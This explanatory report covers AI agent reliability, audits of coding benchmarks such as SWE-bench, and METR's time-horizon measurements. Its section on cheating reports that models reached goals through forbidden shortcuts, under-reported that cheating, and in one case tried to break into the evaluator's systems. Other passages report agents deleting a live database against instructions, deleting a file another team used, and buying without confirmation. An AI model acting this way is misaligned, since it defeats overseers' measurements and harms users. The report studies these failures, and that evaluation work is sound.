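| τ-bench shop, GPT-4o (k = 8) | 61% | under 25% | 2% |
| τ-Knowledge bank, best of any model (k = 4) | 25.5% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
| E-Bench, Kimi K3 (k = 3) | 73.8% | 58.8% | 40% |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra (k = 3) | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24% |

In all four rows, consistency is well above what the average would imply, because failures cluster on particular tasks. A buyer who tests an agent on their own work may learn which ones. Raising a published average to the power k underestimates pass^k, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

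ShellBench's pass rates also need some interpretation because its checklist is strict. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. The agents chose the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 passed, mostly because the others didn't name the files behind their recommendation, as the request had asked. That omission would be a minor annoyance to most diners but a real failure in an accountant's audit trail. Some of the inconsistency between runs may also come from the judge, which graded each run once, as Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. When the team had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

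Of the runs that met every correctness requirement, 9.9% still broke a safety requirement, for example by disclosing private information. In a task about reconciling freight bills, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. But the safety figures partly measure completeness. Among the tasks due for release, the safety requirement that agents failed most often was to make sure someone would collect a child from school, and an answer that didn't mention the child failed.

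Live services make repeated runs harder, since websites change between attempts and real orders cost money. ClawBench sends agents to real shops and booking sites. According to the *ClawBench Leaderboard*, it intercepts the agent's final request and grades first whether the request went to the right address, then its contents. Alibaba's RealReplicaBench instead uses copies of the services for its 107 e-commerce tasks. 数字生命卡兹克 describes one in which a purchasing manager returns to about 300 emails and must find the cheapest qualified supplier among 20. The agent must pass all 23 groups of checks to get any credit. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 65 of the 107 tasks.

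### Whether reliability is improving

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a broader idea of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. They ran every task five times and used twelve measures, which fall under four headings:

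- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome each time, by a similar route and at a similar cost.
- Robustness is how much accuracy survives when the team rewords the instructions, changes the format of the data or makes tools fail at random.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as charging the wrong amount, and how serious the consequences are.

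Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than the overall score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Tool failures had little effect on most models' performance, but many models did worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a problem.

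The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. For each task, they take the success rate p and compute (2p − 1)², then average over tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures; four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task therefore has the same underlying consistency, 0.64, as an agent with a 90% chance. The team chose this measure to separate reliability from capability. But a customer who switched from the first agent to the second would see the chance of five successes in a row rise from 0.001% to 59%, and would say that reliability had improved. The study's finding that consistency has changed little is therefore compatible with a large fall in the number of failures.

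Rabanser and colleagues consider the related objection that a sufficiently capable model will automatically be reliable. They accept that a perfectly accurate model is perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving to harder ones. They also argue that, at the same accuracy, an agent with a fixed set of failures is easier to debug and guard against than one that fails at random. That seems right, and the last and first rows of the table of 90% agents show these two kinds of agent, respectively.

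The same problem appears on easy questions, though it is much smaller. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each prompt is a single question with no tools, so the errors can't come from a harness or a simulated customer. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but the average fell to 85.8% when consistent success across a family was required. The best model scored 92.4% on this stricter measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

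A fall of this size can happen without any hidden weakness, because a model with a 97% chance of answering correctly each time will get four independent answers all right 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Stronger models are much more consistent on the exam. The gap between how often a model succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time ranges from 80.1 points for the least consistent model to 7.6 for the most consistent. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less with it than with text.

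### Checking, retrying and actions that cannot be undone

An agent may not need to be consistent if something catches its mistakes. With a perfect check and unlimited attempts, it is almost certain to eventually succeed at any task it can sometimes do. Programming comes closest to this ideal because automatic tests can reject a bad solution before anyone uses it, and Yao and colleagues regard pass@k as the natural measure for it. Retrying can also be cheap. On ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at about $0.19 each, so three of its attempts cost roughly half as much as one of Astra's at $1.10.

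How much retrying helps depends on how well wrong answers are caught. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones. If the agent retries until the checker accepts an answer, the final answer is right with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25f). That is 97% if the checker lets through one wrong answer in ten, 86% if it lets through half, and still 75% if it lets through all of them. A model that checks its own work may well make the same mistake again when checking. Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't solve this either, since Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were no better on GAIA at assigning higher confidence to their correct answers than to their wrong ones.

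The agent also fails some tasks however often it tries. Even with a perfect checker and three attempts per task, Astra's ShellBench score would have risen only from 62.5% to 75.1%.

Retrying works best when a failed attempt has no lasting effect, as with a search, a draft, a calculation or a change to a copy of the data. It doesn't work when the attempt takes an action that can't be undone. τ-bench's shop allows only one exchange per order, so an agent that exchanges one item too early can't make another. Retrying can also cause errors. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again pays twice. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from Replit, a coding company, that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

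Companies can avoid some of this by letting the agent repeat reversible work as often as necessary and having a person or a strict program approve the one step that can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the output, and that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful in that role but unacceptable without that review. The freight agents in ShellBench only recommended their duplicate payments, so a clerk could still have stopped them, but only by reading every recommendation closely enough to notice that the company had already paid the bill.

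## Audits of benchmark scores

An agent can pass a test eight times out of eight because the test is too weak to catch its mistake, or fail eight times because the answer key is wrong. More runs won't reveal either fault. An auditor checks the benchmark itself for such faults, then works out how much of the published score is still valid.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sets out the steps for an automated auditor of agent benchmarks. The auditor works out what a task asks for, then checks whether the accepted answer is correct, whether the grading script measures what the task asks for, whether the instructions are incomplete or contradictory, and whether the software environment works. If an agent has already attempted the task, the auditor also reads the record of the attempt. Language models can now do much of this reading, so *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large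 Language Models* (2026) could apply one procedure to 168 benchmarks. Training data need a separate check, because even a sound question is a poor test of a model that has memorised the answer.

### How SWE-bench turns old fixes into tasks

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report problems in posts called issues. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to that code.

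Two sets of tests grade the patch. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. Tests in the second set pass on both and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out as a weakness that programmers wrote most of the first set to confirm that one particular fix worked, not to accept every fix that works.

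OpenAI knew that some SWE-bench tasks were unfair. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review.

### Why OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

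In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not specify. One test loaded a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name crashed. In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not describe. For instance, one pull request had fixed three problems and the tests checked all three, but the model received a description of only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

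The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated for the whole benchmark.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task, over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some fixes or task descriptions word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so another model checked the worst cases for this. The probes prove that the models had been exposed to some of the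 tasks, but they don't measure how much that raised their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in it. The recommendation lasted five months (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI audited those tasks too.

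OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it checked the benchmark for broken tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate scores with the broken tasks excluded.

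If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could reach the top score of 80.3% only by passing some of them. That score means about 587 passes out of 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, at least 56 were. A model can pass a broken task because the tests are too weak, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has memorized the original fix.

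### Flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them

Over-strict tests and missing requirements lower scores by failing models that did what the task asked. Low-coverage tests, which check only part of the requested work, raise scores by passing incomplete fixes. Auditors find low coverage harder to spot, because people are more likely to check a test after a surprising failure than after a pass. OpenAI's audit of Verified had little chance of finding it, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. In the Pro audit, the engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%.

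To measure the effect of over-strict tests, which reject some reasonable correct fixes, Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models each task's description and tests. A task was flagged only if both models classified its tests as over-strict. Among tasks whose tests had already been labelled, this method flagged 89% of the over-strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of all tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. The 30 best submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

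Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. One original test required a date form to return the exact string "0-0-0" when a user entered an absurdly large year, although the issue asked only that the form not crash. With looser tests, 61% of the failed patches passed. That would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. But the 61% probably includes some bad patches, because 29% of failed patches also passed when Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged.

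SWE-ABS ran the opposite experiment, with stronger tests for Verified. Aggarwal and Hu report that these rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. Those submissions average about 75%, so the stronger tests would lower their average by around 15 points. The two corrections partly cancel, so the average score after both might be only a few points lower than the published one. This estimate is rough because different teams made the corrections separately. The corrected score would also credit the models with a noticeably different set of tasks.

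Auditors disagree on how many tasks are faulty, partly because they count different things:

| Audit | Benchmark | What counted as a fault | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Verified | Wrong, ambiguous or impossible tasks | 5% to 10% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Verified | Serious faults among 138 often-failed tasks | At least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | Over-strict tests | 23% |
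| OpenAI, agents | Pro | Any of the four main flaws | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Pro | Any of the four main flaws | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | Over-strict tests | 35% |

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) applied one quality standard to three coding benchmarks and kept 461 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, or 63%. It kept 93% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 97% of DeepSWE, so a coding benchmark can have far fewer faulty tasks than SWE-bench Pro.

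Maintainers can also repair a benchmark instead of retiring it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit that proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, after its release. One rule was that a known-correct solution must run reliably within the benchmark's time and memory limits. But after a repair, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones unless someone reruns the old models. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and, where some tasks are cleaner than others, a second score on the cleaner ones.

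### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A patch can pass fair tests and still be code that a project's maintainers would not accept. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each patch, and they either accepted it or requested changes. METR counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejections.

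Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

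The adjustment is reasonable, but 47 patches are a small sample, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty this creates. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, which is still large.

Some of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, and got similar results.

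METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after the maintainer comments. METR thinks better prompting and other elicitation could fix many of the quality problems that maintainers raised. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. In the models' favour, METR told the maintainers to overlook a lack of tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to include.

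METR also counted every failed patch as a rejection, which assumes that the automated tests never fail an acceptable patch. This probably makes the gap look too large. METR looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a problem with only one, but it had not chosen them at random. If overly strict tests are as common as Aggarwal and Hu found, maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that METR counted as rejected.

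There is only weak evidence that the gap between the automated score and the maintainers' acceptance rate is growing, so forecasters shouldn't conclude that it is. The acceptance rate improved by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automated score (standard error 5.5). Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and for scikit-learn the acceptance rate improved faster than the automated score.

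METR's Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, has played down the gap's importance, arguing that capabilities double every three to six months and so even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that pace, maintainers would see the performance that the benchmark shows today in 10 to 20 months. The benchmark score will also have risen by then, so his argument is about delay, and the gap itself could persist. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several releases old. METR adds that the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed down open-source developers in its 2025 trial.

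### Measuring contamination with fresh questions

A model that recites a fix has seen it before, but it might have solved the task anyway. To measure how much such contamination adds to a score, researchers write new questions of the same kind after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on the old and new sets. The new questions may also be harder, which makes it difficult to tell how much of a drop, such as GPT-6 Astra's 61-point drop on newer software flaws, is due to contamination.

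A second model can help separate contamination from extra difficulty, if its training ended before anyone published either set of questions. Suppose a suspect model scores 85% on the old questions and 70% on the fresh ones, while an earlier model scores 50% and 45%. The earlier model cannot have memorised either set, so its 5-point drop measures the extra difficulty of the fresh questions. The other 10 points of the suspect model's drop are probably due to contamination. This assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is less plausible the more the models differ in ability.

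LiveCodeBench groups coding problems by date, which makes it easier to compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training. Ganhotra also cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who sorted the questions in two older coding benchmarks by their similarity to training data. Models did much better on the most similar questions than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Training on similar material may have raised the scores, but common types of problem are likely to be both easier and better represented in training data.

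OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some of this but still published their scores. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI added a note about memorisation to its SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 launch announcement that its screens had flagged some problems.

### Picking the best of many variants

Even when nothing has leaked, a score can also be too high because the developer tested many variants of a model and announced the best result. If ten variants all have a true success rate of 80%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.8 points on a test of 500 tasks. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score nearly 3 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 4.5. The real effect is usually smaller, because variants of the same model tend to fail the same tasks.

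An auditor needs to know how many variants the developer tried, because choosing among them can inflate the score. The usual remedy is to choose the variant on one set of questions and report its score on another. Aggarwal and Hu refined the prompt for their two judges on 138 tasks, froze it, and took their headline accuracy from 206 others. Outsiders can't check whether a company did this with a private benchmark. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test but disclosed nothing about how it built the test.

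### Whether the test measures the claimed ability

A review of construct validity compares the claim people draw from a score, such as "this model can do software engineering", with what the tasks contain. SWE-bench Verified covers 12 Python projects. In METR's sample, the human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. The tasks don't involve deciding what to build, redesigning a large system or answering a reviewer's objections. The score supports the narrower claim that a model can often fix small, already reported problems in well-known Python projects.

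The reviewer next compares the score with an independent measure of the same ability, as METR's study did using the maintainers' decisions. Finally, the reviewer looks for ways to get a high score without the ability, such as memorisation or cheating.

### Cheating on tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it reaches its goal through a shortcut that the task's rules or scope do not allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for published solutions, or attacked the computer running the test instead of the intended target. Every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, tried to break into AISI's own systems from an outside service. Cheating inflates a score because the grader records a problem as solved when the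 model has only found the answer.

Cheating can greatly inflate benchmark scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but they passed only 26.1% without cheating. The sternest warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though warnings made four models cheat more.

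When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

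Counting cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several long tasks, the most informative ones for a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tracker rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space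 deleted a large file that another team was using.

The small differences at the top mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. Subtracting these rates from a capability score would be a mistake, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating, and another benchmark may offer more or fewer opportunities for it.

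Auditors can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI uses a second model to look for cheating and has people read the transcripts, which slows down its results. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The program can reliably count uses of the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find one that nobody planted.

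### Rankings and trends after an audit

A ranking can survive an audit that lowers every score, provided that the flaw costs each model about the same. METR's maintainer study gives a mixed picture. METR converted both sets of results into time horizons, though it warns that these are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length:

| Model | Time horizon, automated tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
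|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. On Verified, the stronger tests in SWE-ABS changed the rank of all 30 leading submissions. A few tasks can reorder submissions with similar scores, so this may be less serious than it sounds. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, looser tests credited each submission with 33 to 60 more tasks. The gap between two submissions could therefore change by up to 5.4 points, so a smaller lead than that on Verified is a poor reason to choose one model over another. Contamination and cheating are a greater threat to rankings than a faulty answer key, because they can help one model a lot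 and another hardly at all.

Large changes in scores over time are harder to attribute entirely to flaws in the benchmark. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points. By the engineers' count, broken tasks could account for at most 34 of those points, even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one. At least 23 points came from tasks that the auditors had not found to be broken, although memorised fixes may have contributed to some of those points.

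## Agent autonomy in test suites and in delegated work

A score of 80% on a coding benchmark doesn't show how large a job an agent can take over, even if every task in the benchmark is sound. METR's time horizon is meant to measure that size in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the metric, and many forecasts of AI progress now rely on it.

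### How METR computes a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty. All the tasks are scored automatically.

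METR had skilled professionals attempt the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR then ran each agent about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted to the results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On this suite, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

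METR based the horizon on how long tasks take humans, and agents are usually much faster. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can run unattended. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. He also warns against assuming that an agent with a horizon of X hours can take over every job shorter than that. It fails half the jobs at its horizon and a fair number of shorter ones.

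METR's time horizons also depend on whose time is measured. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio holds elsewhere, a two-hour horizon corresponds to roughly 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who already knows the code.

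Individual horizons are imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Counting the humans' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is much more trustworthy than any single horizon. However, the growth rate might also be distorted if METR used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

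### What a higher success rate does to the horizon

METR also publishes horizons at an 80% success rate, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A drop of this size is normal, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

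Estimating horizons beyond 80% requires assuming a shape for the curve. METR's formula has two unknowns, so GPT-5's two horizons determine both (β is about 0.81), and the formula then gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds.

An alternative, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), is to assume that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a job, where the job's length is the time a human would need. The success rate p then decays exponentially with the job's length t, as p = 2^(−t/h), where h is again the 50% horizon. This gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about two minutes.

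| Required success rate | METR's curve through both points | Constant failure rate set by the 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

The constant rate seems to fail at 80%, where it predicts 44 minutes and METR reports 25, but METR's figure depends partly on the curve it assumes. According to the note for METR, a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately, so an agent's 80% horizon may fall when it gets better at very long tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two kinds of curve on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. Both give almost the same ranking of models and horizons of the same order of magnitude, so the choice between them matters little at 50%, though it matters a good deal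 at 99%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's approach did. In their fit, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

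GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside that flat stretch. If 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard for an agent, a tiny change in its success rate can move the 80% horizon from one length to the other, so the 25-minute figure is best treated as rough.

The METR author thinks no existing benchmark could measure a 99% horizon. A fit would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR's whole suite had 228 tasks at the start of 2026, and auditors have found much higher fault rates in well-known coding benchmarks. A published 99% horizon therefore mainly reflects the formula used to calculate it.

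### METR's November 2026 results

Models had begun to outgrow the suite by the end of 2025. METR (2026) enlarged it in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then reported METR's results on new and harder tasks. The 50% horizons of public models now reach 27 hours, more than three working days. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month pace. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

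The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent reliability, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

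Part of the reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This is easiest when a program can do the scoring. Benchmark designers favour the same kind of task for the same reason. The METR author concludes that evaluators would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for training to avoid overestimating real-world performance, which is hard.

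Kwa and colleagues had already looked for this weakness in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or resources are limited. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is reasonably good evidence that progress carries over to somewhat messier work, but even the messiest of these tasks had automatic scoring.

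Differences between domains are larger. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The measure may not apply to some kinds of work. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly track the hours involved, did not predict whether a model could do it.

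The Remote Labor Index, released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests agents on a much wider range of freelance work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version, and the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. GPT-5's curve gives a 21% chance of success on a software task of that length, so length can explain only a small part of the failure. The agents tested are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably much better.

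### What companies record about delegated work

AI companies can also measure how often agents finish tasks their own staff delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports such figures. In October, agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

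These four percentages are enough for a crude estimate of OpenAI's internal time horizons. If each band stands for its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a curve of METR's type through the two points gives the following:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
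| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% estimate is also much less reliable than the 50% estimate because it lies far outside the two bands.

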